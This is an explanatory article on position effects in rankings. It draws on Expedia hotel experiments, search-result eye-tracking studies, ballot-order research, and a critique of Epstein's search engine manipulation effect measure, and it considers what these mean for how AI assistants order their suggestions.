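# Ranking order and position effects in AI recommendations

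## What is a position effect, and why is it hard to measure?

A ranking is an ordered list of options, or the rule that produces the order. Search engines rank web pages, travel sites rank hotels, and shops rank products. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude seldom number their suggestions, but they still rank them, because they have to write one before the others.

People pick early options more often than late ones. Part of that gap arises because a good ranking puts good options near the top. The rest is the position effect, which is how much an option's place in the list, rather than its merits, changes how often people pick it.

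Suppose a user with a free evening asks an assistant what to do, and the assistant suggests a television series, a novel and a language lesson. It could list them in any of six orders. It puts the series first, and the user watches the series. The user may have chosen it because a series suits a tired person on a weekday, or they might have chosen the novel if it had come first. Neither one conversation nor a million in the same order can show which explanation is right, because the series comes first every time.

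Position is only one way an option can get ahead. Another is salience, which is how much an option stands out through its size, a badge, a picture, a box around it or a fuller description. If the assistant spends four sentences on the series and six words on the language lesson, the series is more salient wherever it appears. Yue, Patel and Roehrig made the same point about search engines in *Beyond position bias*. People decide whether to click on a result from its title, summary and address, so we would expect more attractive-looking results to draw extra clicks.

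The size of a position effect can be stated as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. If 20% of people pick the series when it is listed first and 10% pick it when it is listed second, the difference is 10 percentage points. The ratio sets the pick rate for one position, here the first, to 1, so the second position gets 0.5 because the pick rate halved. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes the ratio as the common form in research on position bias.

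### Why a log of picks is not enough

The standard model splits a pick into two steps. A person has to look at an option, and then has to like it. The chance of looking is the examination probability, and in the simplest version of the model it depends on nothing except the option's place in the list. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used this model for search results. In plain words it reads:

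pick rate = examination probability of the place × appeal of the option

Appeal here is the share of people who would pick the option once they had looked at it.

Suppose the series, the novel and the language lesson are suggested in that order and are equally appealing, so that 20% of the people who look at any one of them pick it. If everybody looks at the first suggestion, half look at the second and a quarter look at the third, the pick rates are 20%, 10% and 5%. Someone who used recorded picks to measure quality would wrongly conclude that the series was four times as good as the language lesson.

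Unfortunately the log fits the opposite story just as well. Suppose every user reads all three suggestions, and the series really does appeal to 20% of them, the novel to 10% and the lesson to 5%. The log again shows 20%, 10% and 5%. The stories only come apart when the assistant changes the order:

| Option | Pick rate in the original order | Pick rate in reverse order, if only place matters | Pick rate in reverse order, if only quality matters |
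|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Novel | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Language lesson | 5% | 20% | 5% |

In click data, the effect of position is confounded with relevance. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* that a search engine records clicks but does not separately record whether the user looked at a result and whether the user found it relevant. A missing click could therefore mean either that the user never saw the result or that the user did not want it. Sometimes even less is recorded. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), who worked with a Japanese platform for one-off work shifts, note in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* that researchers on job search often know what people finally chose but not which options they had.

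Real rankings make this worse because they are usually fairly good. Suppose the series appeals to 30% of the people who look at it, the novel to 20% and the lesson to 10%, and the assistant ranks them in that order. With the same falling attention as before, the pick rates are 30%, 10% and 2.5%. The series is three times as appealing as the lesson but is picked twelve times as often.

A position effect is hard to measure when an option's position is tied to whether it is correct. In the source file of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four possible answers each, the correct answer always comes first, and the experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) accidentally kept that order. Human participants chose the first option 38.2% of the time on those questions, against 20.9% on other multiple-choice sets where the order was random. The paper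 treats the excess as a positional bias, but participants who knew the answer would also have chosen the first option, so the excess may only reflect correct answers. On the randomised sets, participants chose the first option slightly less often than the 25% expected by chance, so those sets show no general preference for it.

The mistake can also reinforce itself. *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* describes how a page that happens to be popular early on gets the top place, which brings it clicks that help keep it there. Collecting more clicks doesn't correct the mistake. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a ranking program that treated clicks as direct evidence of relevance more or less stopped improving as the data grew, while one that corrected for the probability that users had examined each result approached the quality of a program trained on human relevance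 ratings.

### Shuffling the order

Randomising the order separates the effect of place from the effect of quality. If the assistant shows each user one of the six orders at random, each suggestion appears in each place a third of the time. All three suggestions then average the same pick rate, about 11.7%, if only place matters, but keep their rates of 20%, 10% and 5% if only quality matters. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI agents chose songs from a list, and in some conditions each agent got its own random order. Any preference for early places therefore could not systematically favour any one song.

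Averages can hide a position effect, though. If the order is random, a chooser who always takes the first option will pick every option about equally often and so look indifferent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI models that shop for a user, gives this warning about an even split between two products. The analyst therefore has to record the position of each pick as well as the option picked, and compare the results by option, which shows appeal, and by position, which shows the position effect.

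Shuffling usually gives users a worse list while it lasts, but some companies have done it. The travel site Expedia released a dataset of roughly 10 million hotel listings as users saw them, and *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) reports that about 30% of the searches were in random order. The hotel-booking experiment in *The Power of Rankings* also used random variation at Expedia and found a smaller position effect than earlier work without such variation.

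Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel used a less disruptive method, swapping two results and leaving the rest in place. Suppose the series gets 20% of picks at the top and 5% when it trades places with the third suggestion. The series has not changed, so under the model a quarter as many people examine third place as first. On a live search engine for scientific articles, they swapped the top result with the result at a randomly chosen place down to the 21st, and estimated that examination fell to roughly 12% of its level at the top.

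Agarwal and colleagues estimated position effects without deliberately swapping results. A search company often uses several ranking formulas at once, and two formulas will often put the same result in different places. If chance decides which formula a user gets, these differences work like swaps. On 877,689 queries from Google Drive's search box, this method gave nearly the same examination probabilities as a real swap experiment. The raw click rate by place was further from the swap experiment's results than any other estimate they compared.

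Even with good data, the examination model is a simplification. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell et al. (2008) changed the order of results on a major search engine and compared how well simple models of attention fit the resulting clicks. A model in which attention declines steadily with position fit poorly. For the early positions, the cascade model fit best. It assumes that people read from the top and leave as soon as they find a worthwhile result.

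In a cascade model, users read suggestions in order and stop when they pick one, so the number who reach the third depends on how appealing the first two are. If each suggestion appeals to 20% of its readers, 80% of users go on to the second and 64% to the third, and the pick rates are 20%, 16% and 12.8%. If the first suggestion instead appeals to 80% of users, only 20% read the second.

The size of the position effect also differs between options in the same list, so no single number describes it. In the examination model, with the probabilities used above, an option with 20% appeal gains 10 percentage points by moving from second place to first, while an option with 10% appeal gains only 5. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) reports a similar pattern in hotel data, where hotels that start with more in their favour tend to gain more clicks from a higher place.

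### Attention, inference and the order of evidence

A randomised experiment can establish that place matters and still leave open how it works on people. There are at least three routes.

In the examination model, position affects choice through attention, because people never get to the later options. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded the eye movements of 29 Cornell students as they searched with Google. The students looked most at the first two results and far less at those below about sixth place, probably because they had to scroll to see them. A common explanation for why people stop early is that they save mental effort and settle for something good enough.

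With inference, by contrast, the person sees several options and takes a high place as a sign of quality. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) discusses both this explanation and the effort-saving one. The Cornell students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, yet clicked on the first far more. Lack of attention cannot explain that difference. Google's first result may usually have been better, or the students may have trusted Google's order.

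To find out, the researchers recruited more students, showed some of them pages with the top two results swapped, and had independent judges rate the results. On the unswapped pages, when the judges thought the first result was better, students who clicked on only one of the top two chose it 19 times out of 20. When the judges thought the second result was better, students chose it only 2 times out of 7. If order had no influence, students should have chosen the better result about equally often in both cases. On the swapped pages, when the second result was better, the first still got 10 clicks and the second got 7. These numbers are very small and come from a phase with usable eye-tracking data for 16 people.

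Later work has not settled how strong this trust is. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, also found that students were strongly drawn to higher links even when their summaries were less relevant. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated that experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Position still had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but relevance determined what they clicked. With so few participants, it is hard to tell whether habits had changed or the sample was unusual.

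The attention and inference routes are also hard to tell apart from clicks alone. In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, 30 Dublin undergraduates used an imitation of Google that sometimes reversed the order of its results. Google's top-rated result drew 70% of first clicks when it was listed first and 10% when it was listed last. Its tenth-rated result drew 41% when listed first and 2% when listed last. This pattern could come from trust in Google or from stopping at the first acceptable result. The article leans toward the second explanation, partly because some students went to the bottom of the reversed list to find the best result.

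The examination model also gives wrong estimates when people infer quality from rank. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) separates an item's real relevance from its perceived relevance, which a high place can raise. Suppose first place raises the appeal of the series from 20% to 30% among those who look at it. The three pick rates become 30%, 10% and 5%. Dividing each by the share of people who looked gives 30%, 20% and 20%, so the series wrongly appears better than the others.

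The last route is the order of evidence, where what a person reads first affects how they judge the rest. Here the user reads about all three options and doesn't treat the order as a sign of which is best. Suppose the assistant begins with the language lesson and says that twenty minutes a day adds up. The user is then already thinking about wasted time when they read about the series. If the assistant had begun with the series and described it as a way to unwind, the lesson might have sounded like homework. The equivalent for opinions is an order effect on belief, in which someone who reads equal amounts of both sides shifts toward the view they read first.

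Studies of clicks on search results provide little evidence about this route, and the examination model excludes it. As *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* explains, the model assumes that the quality of the surrounding results makes no difference. The Cornell experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because students who saw Google's list in reverse, and so encountered weaker results first, clicked on less relevant results on average. But reversing a list changes which results people see as well as their order, so this is at best indirect evidence about the effect of reading order.

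Judging an assistant's influence requires knowing which of the three routes produced a position effect, but an effect of 10 percentage points looks the same in each case. A user who skimmed the answer and missed the language lesson never considered it, and a shorter answer might have prevented that. A user who treated the order as advice acted sensibly if the assistant put the series first because it suited the user, but made a mistake if it came first for an unrelated reason. The influence of the order of evidence is harder to detect, because the user has read everything and can give honest reasons for choosing the series, though those reasons might have been different if the same three descriptions had come in another order. The same uncertainty applies to the disputed experiments on search results and votes, where the choice matters much more.

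## How much does position change what people pick?

Position effects are easiest to measure where chance decides the order. Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order, a few research teams quietly rearranged Google results, and several US states draw lots for the order of names on the ballot. People favoured options near the top in all three settings, but the size of the effect varied widely.

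### Hotels in random order

Raluca Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* uses hotel lists that Expedia put in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches between November 2012 and June 2013, with about 27 hotels on the average list. Expedia shuffled the list in about a third of these searches and otherwise used its normal order, which started with the hotels it expected a customer to want. Ursu explains in an early draft that Expedia uses the shuffled lists to train its ranking program on data free from the position bias of its normal order.

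A customer on the results page sees each hotel's price, star rating and review score. The customer can click on a hotel to open a page with more pictures and reviews, and can book from there. The data therefore separate the decision to open a hotel's page from the decision to book.

Position changed what people opened. In the 2016 dissertation that became the published paper, Ursu compared hotels of similar price and quality on the shuffled lists. Customers opened hotels in the top five places 6.2 percentage points more often than hotels below twentieth place. The advantage over those lowest hotels was 2.7 points for sixth to tenth place, 1.4 points for eleventh to fifteenth and 0.8 points for sixteenth to twentieth. Customers opened about 4% of the hotels on these lists, so 6.2 points is a large gap.

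Once a customer had opened a hotel, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. Customers booked about 7% of the hotels they opened, and this rate differed by less than 0.01 percentage points between the top five places and those below twentieth, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Position still affected bookings overall because it affected which hotels customers opened, and they had to open a hotel to book it.

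The result would have been different with Expedia's normal lists. Customers who opened a hotel's page from those lists were also more likely to book it if it was placed high, probably because Expedia puts better hotels higher.

Ursu also estimated what a place in the list is worth in money, using Martin Weitzman's 1979 model of search. In this model, opening a hotel's page takes effort, and a person does it only if the expected improvement over the best hotel found so far is worth that effort. Suppose a hotel looks as if it would be worth $100 to a traveller on top of its price, and its page will show that the true figure is either $120 or $80, with equal chances. If opening the page takes $5 worth of effort, the traveller should open it as long as the best hotel found so far is worth less than $110, because a half chance of gaining $10 is worth $5. If the same hotel is further down the list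 and opening it takes $7 worth of effort, the cutoff falls to $106. A traveller who has already found a hotel worth $108 would therefore open this one in the higher place but skip it in the lower one.

Ursu found that the cost to a user of clicking on a hotel rises by an average of $1.92 for each place down the list (the estimate in the dissertation was $2.64). Earlier studies of hotel sites, which did not have randomly ordered lists, gave estimates as high as $35.

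The $1.92 figure assumes that people neglect low-placed hotels because reaching them takes effort, not because they expect them to be worse. Ursu tested this assumption using "opaque offers", advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels that Expedia often puts in fifth place. The advertisement pushes the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth place without changing its rank. Customers were about two percentage points less likely to open a hotel when the advertisement had pushed it down. If they cared only about its rank among the other hotels, the advertisement should have made no difference.

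This test is weaker than the rest of the study. The margin of error runs from almost nothing to four points, and the data do not record clicks on the advertisement, which may have drawn some customers away. Ursu thinks this was rare, and she found a similar drop among customers who went on to open hotels further down. But even a perfect result would show only that effort matters. Customers could still be treating position as a sign of quality, because they may think less of a hotel in sixth place without allowing for the advertisement.

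Expedia also released only searches in which the customer opened at least one hotel, so the data leave out people who looked at a shuffled list and gave up. People who sorted or filtered the list themselves are missing too. On a similar travel site, about a third of customers did so, and they probably rely least on the order the site gives them.

### Which hotels gain most

Rafael Greminger's *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (last revised March 2026) uses the shuffled lists to study which hotels gain most from a high position. Moving an average hotel up one place raised the chance that a customer opened it by 0.14 percentage points and the chance that a customer booked it by 0.008 points. In an average list of 26 hotels, moving from the middle to the top adds 1.8 points to an average opening rate of 4.4% and 0.1 points to an average booking rate of 0.27%, increases of about 40% each.

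Cheaper hotels gained more from moving up the list. Moving up one place raised openings by 0.19 points for a hotel at the 10th percentile of price, compared with less than 0.07 points for one at the 90th percentile. For bookings, the gains were 0.013 and 0.0025 points. Hotels that attract more clicks and bookings at any position also gained more from moving up, as the examination model predicts.

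Greminger points out that if people could easily find the good hotels at the bottom of the list, those hotels would gain little from moving to the top.

The order therefore affects how many hotels people open and book in total, as well as which ones. Greminger's estimates imply that if Expedia moved a cheap hotel up ten places and an expensive one down ten, the cheap hotel would gain about 1.9 points in openings and the expensive one would lose less than 0.7.

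Simulations of hotel rankings disagree about whether a site's interests conflict with its customers' interests. Greminger simulated lists designed to maximize the site's revenue, bookings, or the benefit to customers. All of them beat both a random order and Expedia's own order on all three measures. In Ursu's earlier simulations, ordering hotels by their estimated appeal to customers helped customers but reduced the site's revenue in three of the four destinations she studied. Both used the same data, so the disagreement comes largely from their models. In Ursu's model, customers see the whole list at once, but opening low-placed hotels takes more effort. In Greminger's, customers discover hotels by scrolling and may never learn that the lower ones exist.

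Greminger's version seems closer to how people use a long web page, but he admits that he cannot tell from the data whether people stop scrolling because it is tedious or because they expect worse hotels further down. The Expedia evidence therefore supports the attention route, and the flat booking rate suggests that position has little effect on people who have read a hotel's page. But some people may never open that page because they expect lower-ranked hotels to be worse.

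### Search results in the wrong order

On Expedia, customers can see a price and a star rating before they click. A search result gives them less information, and position seems to matter more there.

In the Cornell eye-tracking experiment, Joachims and colleagues showed some students Google's top two results in swapped order. Based on their click counts, students clicked the result Google ranked first in 42% of searches when it appeared first and 12% when it appeared second. For the result Google ranked second, the figures were 34% when it appeared first and 8% when it appeared second. These are large effects for a move of one place, but they rest on only 85 normal and 114 swapped searches.

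Eye tracking showed that students compared few results before clicking. When they clicked the top result, they had already looked at the second 57% of the time, the third 30% of the time and the fourth 17% of the time. In most of these cases, they could not have preferred the first result to the fourth, because they had not looked at the fourth.

Other students unknowingly got Google's list in reverse order. The average position of their clicks moved from 2.7 to 4.0 on a list of ten, but it would have moved to about 8.3 if they had followed the good results to the bottom of the page. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80. Pan and colleagues likewise found that students who got a worse order examined the page more closely, but the extra care did not make up for the worse list.

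In a German repeat of this work, Schultheiß and colleagues found a smaller effect. The best result drew up to 80% of first clicks in Google's normal order, about 55% in second place, and still about 50% at the bottom of a reversed list. Students with the reversed list spent 38 seconds on the page on average, against 17 seconds for those with the normal list, so they seem to have noticed something was off and searched harder.

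The difference has several possible explanations. Many of the German students were studying library and information management, and may have taken courses on web searching. The German team also had students rate the results after each task, while the earlier studies used outside judges. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an improvement, but it could exaggerate the role of relevance, because a student who has just clicked on a result has a reason to rate it highly.

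Studies of search results give more support than the Expedia data to the idea that people infer quality from position. Glick et al. analysed click rates on search results and found that rank works partly by directing people's attention. They attributed most of its effect to reputation, because people who don't know a website rely on the search engine's reputation instead. This could explain why the Cornell students trusted the top result so much, while position made no difference to Expedia's customers once they had opened a hotel's page. The page gave them better information about the hotel than its position did.

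### Names on a ballot

Ballots provide much larger samples and a choice that people care about. Since 1975, California has ordered the candidates for statewide offices by a randomly drawn alphabet. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to study elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, order made little difference to major-party candidates. In primaries, where voters cannot use the party label to choose between candidates, those listed first gained one to three percentage points, and in nonpartisan races they gained about three.

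Researchers disagree about whether major-party candidates are immune to name-order effects. *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect* examined 402 candidates in 76 statewide elections in California and found a small effect with every statistical method used.

The pattern is clearest in Texas, where each county is supposed to draw its own random order. Grant (2017), in *The Ballot Order Effect is Huge*, analysed 24 primary and runoff contests from 2014, with 59 candidates and about 225 counties. Moving from last to first on the ballot added seven to ten points in judicial races. The magazine Mother Jones reported that most of the study's other estimates were between three and five points, and that the effect was only one or two points in high-profile races.

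Grant compared many races on the same ballots, so differences between states or voters cannot explain this pattern. The difference between races is how much voters know. However, Today@Sam (2016), the news service of Grant's university, reported that the Texas order was not always as random as the law requires. If local officials sometimes put a favourite first, the effect would look larger than it is.

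Results from other elections are mostly similar to those from Texas. The Center for Civic Design (2025), a US nonprofit that advises election offices, describes a study of Ohio in which being listed first almost always helped candidates, especially in races with little publicity. Ballot Access News reports that Grant more recently estimated that ballot order influences about 2% of voters in general elections.

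The Center for Civic Design also cites a study of the 2000 presidential election in which George W. Bush did ten points better when his name was listed first than when it was listed last. An effect that large, in a race where nearly every voter had heard of him, is hard to reconcile with Ho and Imai's results for major-party candidates, so it seems safer to treat it as an outlier.

Being listed first also helps some candidates more than others. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) studied more than 29,000 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021. All groups of candidates gained from being listed first, but non-white candidates gained significantly more than white ones. The gap varied with the makeup of the electorate and the timing of the election.

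Election officials can rotate the names so that each candidate is listed first in some precincts. Voters still favour the first name, but the candidates share the benefit. Suppose first place adds four points, and four candidates are each listed first in a quarter of the precincts, all of equal size. Each candidate then gains one point overall, so none has an advantage over the others from position.

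A single random draw is fair in a weaker sense. Everyone has the same chance of first place beforehand, but whoever wins the draw keeps the whole advantage. New Hampshire used to randomise the order of names and then rotate it from precinct to precinct. *Election by Lottery* (Miller, 2010) recounts how the state dropped the rotation for its 2008 presidential primaries and drew a single starting letter for all ballots. The letter was Z, followed by A, so Hillary Clinton's name came before Barack Obama's everywhere in the state. Clinton won, after polls had shown her as much as thirteen points behind. Miller suggests ballot order as one possible cause that most people overlooked. Nobody can check this, because no precinct listed Obama's name before Clinton's.

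New York City, by contrast, rotated the names on its ballots. The Center for Civic Design describes a 1998 study there in which the advantage of being listed first was larger than the winner's margin of victory, so without rotation, ballot position would probably have decided the outcome.

Effort explains less of the position effect on a ballot than on a website, because the list is short and marking the last name takes no more work than marking the first. Voters who know nothing about the candidates may pick the first name they don't object to, much as in the cascade model. Some may also assume that the first name is the leading candidate. Both explanations would produce larger effects in obscure races, and vote totals cannot separate them.

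### Badges and boxes

The same Expedia data allow a rough comparison between position and salience, because some hotels carried a promotion. In the dissertation, Ursu found that customers were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to open these hotels than hotels with the same position, price, star rating and review score. Moving up one place on the list added about 0.19 points on average, so a promotion did about as much as moving up six places.

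Promotions also differed from position in how often a click led to a booking. Customers who opened a promoted hotel were about one percentage point more likely to book it, on a base of about 7%. Promotions may tell people something useful, such as that the price is lower than usual. But hotels choose when to run promotions, and they may do so when they have another advantage that the data don't record. The comparison is only suggestive because the order of the list was random and the promotions were not.

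Boxes of news, pictures and videos can change the position effect. Schultheiß and colleagues note that people look mostly at the top of a plain list of links, but their attention spreads out much more when Google mixes in these features. They removed all such features from their test pages, and the Cornell team removed the advertisements. The experiments therefore measured position effects on plainer pages than most people use, and the effects may not carry over to a page full of boxes.

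### Comparing the sizes

| Choice | Change of place | Change in pick rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a hotel (*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*) | Middle to top of 26 | Up 1.8 points on an average of 4.4% |
| Booking a hotel (*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*) | Middle to top of 26 | Up 0.1 points on an average of 0.27% |
| Clicking Google's best result, Cornell (Joachims and colleagues) | Second to first | 12% to 42% of searches |
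| Clicking Google's best result, Germany (Schultheiß and colleagues) | Second to first | 55% to 80% of first clicks |
| Voting in a judicial race, Texas (Grant) | Last to first | Up 7 to 10 points |
| Voting in a high-profile race, Texas (Grant) | Last to first | Up 1 to 2 points |
| Voting in a nonpartisan race, California (Ho and Imai) | Later to first | Up about 3 points |

Which effects are largest depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or as relative gains. Hotels have some of the smallest effects in the table in percentage points, but a hotel's 40% relative gain is larger than the 22% gain of a judicial candidate who goes from 45% to 55% of the vote. When people choose among dozens of options, each option starts with a low pick rate, so even a large relative gain adds few percentage points.

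Knowledge seems to matter most. The effect of position shrinks when voters have heard of the candidates, and it disappears when travellers have read a hotel's page. The German students may be another example, if their training helped them judge results for themselves.

It is less clear how much the number of options matters. If people tire of reading, position should have a larger effect in longer lists, but none of these experiments varied only the length of the list. Ursu found the same pattern in destinations with few hotels as elsewhere, and position can have a strong effect on ballots even when the list is short.

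The Expedia results give little support for the idea that position matters less when more money is at stake. Opening a hotel's page is free, while the trips in Greminger's sample lasted about three nights at an average listed price of about $170 a night. Yet moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised bookings by 38%, nearly as much as the roughly 40% increase in page openings. People may well have thought hard before booking, but they were choosing among the few hotels they had opened, and the order had already influenced which ones those were.

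## Can the order of search results change opinions and votes?

On Expedia, the order of the list mostly affected which hotels people opened. The order of search results could affect opinions in the same way, by changing which pages people read. A voter who looks up two candidates might open only the first four results out of thousands. If all four praise the same candidate, the voter may come away preferring that candidate, even though no page was hidden or altered.

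The psychologist Robert Epstein and his co-author Ronald Robertson coined the term search engine manipulation effect (SEME) for a shift in opinions or votes toward the side that search results place on top. Epstein has since told the US Senate that the effect is moving millions of votes. His critics mostly accept that it appears in his experiments, but they dispute how large it is and how much of it would remain in a real campaign.

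### The 2015 experiments

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five experiments with 4,556 people in total. In four of them, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be prime minister of Australia in 2010. Epstein and Robertson wanted voters without an opinion, and participants in the first experiment rated their familiarity with the candidates at an average of 1.4 on a scale of 1 to 10.

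Each participant read short biographies of both candidates, rated them, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with five pages of six results each. Afterwards they rated the candidates and voted again.

All participants could open the same 30 search results, which led to real web pages about the election, but the order differed between groups. Independent raters had scored how far each page favoured one candidate or the other. One group's list began with the pages most favourable to Gillard, had the neutral pages in the middle and ended with the pages most favourable to Abbott. Another group got the reverse order, and a control group got a list that alternated between the two sides. Participants were assigned to groups at random.

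Epstein and Robertson ran the first three experiments in San Diego, with 102 people in each, and hid the bias a little better each time. In the second experiment they swapped the 4th result with the 27th, which put one page favouring the other candidate among the six results on the first page. In the third they swapped the 3rd with the 28th. The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

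The last experiment was closer to real life. During India's 2014 parliamentary election, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided English-speaking voters who had not yet voted. Each person got a list that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These voters knew the candidates well, with average familiarity ratings between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10. There was no control group.

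The lists made a big difference to how people voted when they knew almost nothing about the candidates. In the large online experiment, 70% of participants voted for Gillard after using the list that favoured her, 54% after using the alternating list, and 33% after using the list that favoured Abbott. With 700 people in each group, gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Epstein and Robertson wrote that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and they found shifts of up to 80% in some demographic groups. They also described the bias as easy to hide, and 99.5% of participants in India gave no sign of noticing it.

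### What the percentages mean

Both numbers are values of a measure that Epstein and Robertson invented, vote manipulation power or VMP. It is the percentage increase, over all the biased groups together, in people choosing the candidate their own list favoured. If x people chose that candidate before searching and x′ people did so afterwards, then:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticised this measure in an article for the organisation AlgorithmWatch (Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*). Her main example is the first San Diego experiment. Among the 34 people with the Gillard list, 8 chose Gillard before searching and 22 afterwards. Among the 34 with the Abbott list, 23 chose Abbott before and 24 afterwards. The increase is (22 − 8) + (24 − 23) = 15 people, and the starting number is 8 + 23 = 31, so VMP is 15/31, or 48%.

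That figure combines two very unequal results, since Gillard gained 14 votes from the list favoring her and Abbott gained one from the list favoring him. The Gillard group also started with unusually few Gillard supporters, 8 compared with 17 in the control group, so part of her gain may be a return to a more typical level of support.

Zweig's main objection is that VMP adds up the shifts toward both candidates, while anyone who wanted to manipulate an election would favour only one. In the online experiment, VMP was 37.1%, almost exactly the gap between Gillard's 70% support with the list favouring her and her 33% with the list favouring Abbott. A search engine that started to favour Gillard would raise her support from 54% with the alternating list to 70%, or 16 percentage points. Favouring Abbott would lower it by 21 points. These effects are still very large, but they are about half the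 VMP figure.

VMP is also easy to misread. Suppose 100 undecided voters split evenly between two candidates, and all of them see results that favour the first. If ten voters then switch to her, she has 60 votes. VMP is 20%, because ten is a fifth of her original 50, even though only 10% of all the voters switched.

Epstein and Robertson use VMP to calculate the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn. They multiply the share of voters who are online by the share of those who are undecided and by VMP. With 80% online, 10% undecided and a VMP of 25%, the margin is 2% of the vote. Zweig rejects the formula because VMP combines both manipulations. But the formula gives the right margin in a two-candidate race that starts level, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. In the example above, ten switchers turn a tie into a lead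 of 20 votes out of 100, which matches the VMP of 20%. Epstein and Robertson's mistake is to describe VMP here as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. In a level two-candidate race, that proportion is only half of VMP.

With three candidates, the two figures are even further apart. In India, 728 people began by supporting the candidate their list favoured, and 77 more did so after searching, a VMP of 10.6%. In the group whose list favoured him, Gandhi gained 4% of all voters, Kejriwal 2% and Modi 4%. Zweig considers this range of 2 to 4% the clearest statement of the result. Among people who did not already support the favoured candidate, between 3% and 10% moved.

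VMP can exceed 100%, so it cannot be read as a share of voters. Zweig imagines three groups of 600 people in which each candidate starts with 200 votes and rises to 420 in the group whose list favours them, which gives a VMP of 110%.

The table shows VMP alongside the net share of participants who moved toward the favoured candidate, calculated from Epstein and Robertson's published vote counts.

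| Experiment | People with a biased list | VMP | Net share who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, bias not hidden | 68 | 48.4% | 22% |
| San Diego, 4th result swapped | 68 | 63.3% | 28% |
| San Diego, 3rd result swapped | 68 | 36.7% | 16% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 37.1% | 19% |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 4% |

All four experiments on the Australian election produced a vote manipulation power (VMP) well above 20%. The Indian experiment, the only one in which voters knew the candidates, reached about 20% only after Epstein and Robertson removed 56 people who had moved away from the candidate their list favoured. The figures imply that 133 people moved toward the favoured candidate and 56 moved away, for a net gain of 77. Excluding the 56 raises the gain to 133 on a base of 672, or 19.8%.

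They removed these people on the grounds that a search engine could learn which users react against a biased list and show them something else. But they identified the 56 by their votes after the search, which no search engine could know in advance. The method would also show an effect where none exists. If the order did nothing and 100 people changed their minds at random in each direction, dropping the 100 who moved against the bias would leave an apparent gain of 100.

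The 80% figure comes from one subgroup out of many. Zweig places it in India, but it belongs to moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. The highest value in India was 72.7%, for unemployed men in Kerala. She compares the search through subgroups to throwing a fair die until a run of sixes turns up, and she notes that the size of the subgroup is unknown. It can be estimated from the margin of error, though. Epstein and Robertson give a range of 62.5% to 97.5%, which implies that only about 20 moderate Republicans initially supported the candidate their list favoured. For the men in Kerala the number is about 11. Moderate Republicans probably did respond to the order, since the whole sample did, but a figure as high as 80% is to be expected among many noisy estimates from small subgroups.

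Epstein's group has kept using VMP. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) added a measure close to one that Zweig recommends, the share of each group that moved toward or away from the favoured candidate. But the group's 2025 paper, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, still describes the original experiments as evidence that biased results can easily shift between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. The highest net share in any of those five experiments was far below 80%, at 28% in a group of 68 people.

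### Warnings, labels and alternating results

The main purpose of the 2017 paper was to find ways to weaken the effect. In the days before the 2015 British election, Epstein and colleagues recruited 3,600 people online, mostly Americans, and gave them 30 pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, 15 in favour of each. A third of the participants followed the earlier procedure, and their VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the first online experiment. The result therefore replicates, at least when the same researchers use the same design with similar participants.

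Another third saw a banner at the top of the page that warned that the results favoured one candidate and named him, and VMP fell to 22.1%. The remaining participants saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate the linked page favoured, and VMP fell further, to 13.8%.

The labels seem to have changed what people read. Participants who saw them spent more time on lower results and clicked on them more, with a substantial increase around the 16th result, where the labels switched to the other candidate. Epstein and colleagues think this deeper searching explains why labels worked better than the banner alone. But a banner that warns of bias also strongly hints at what the experimenters hope to see, and some participants may have acted accordingly. Earlier research on vaccination searches, which Epstein and colleagues describe, is another reason for caution, because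 general warnings about misleading information did little there unless clear facts came with them.

It is also unclear who would supply the labels. A search company that wanted to tilt an election would not label its own results, so Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension made by someone else. The extension would have to detect automatically which side each page favors, which is hard even for people. In research they cite, people trained to spot biased language were right less than 60% of the time.

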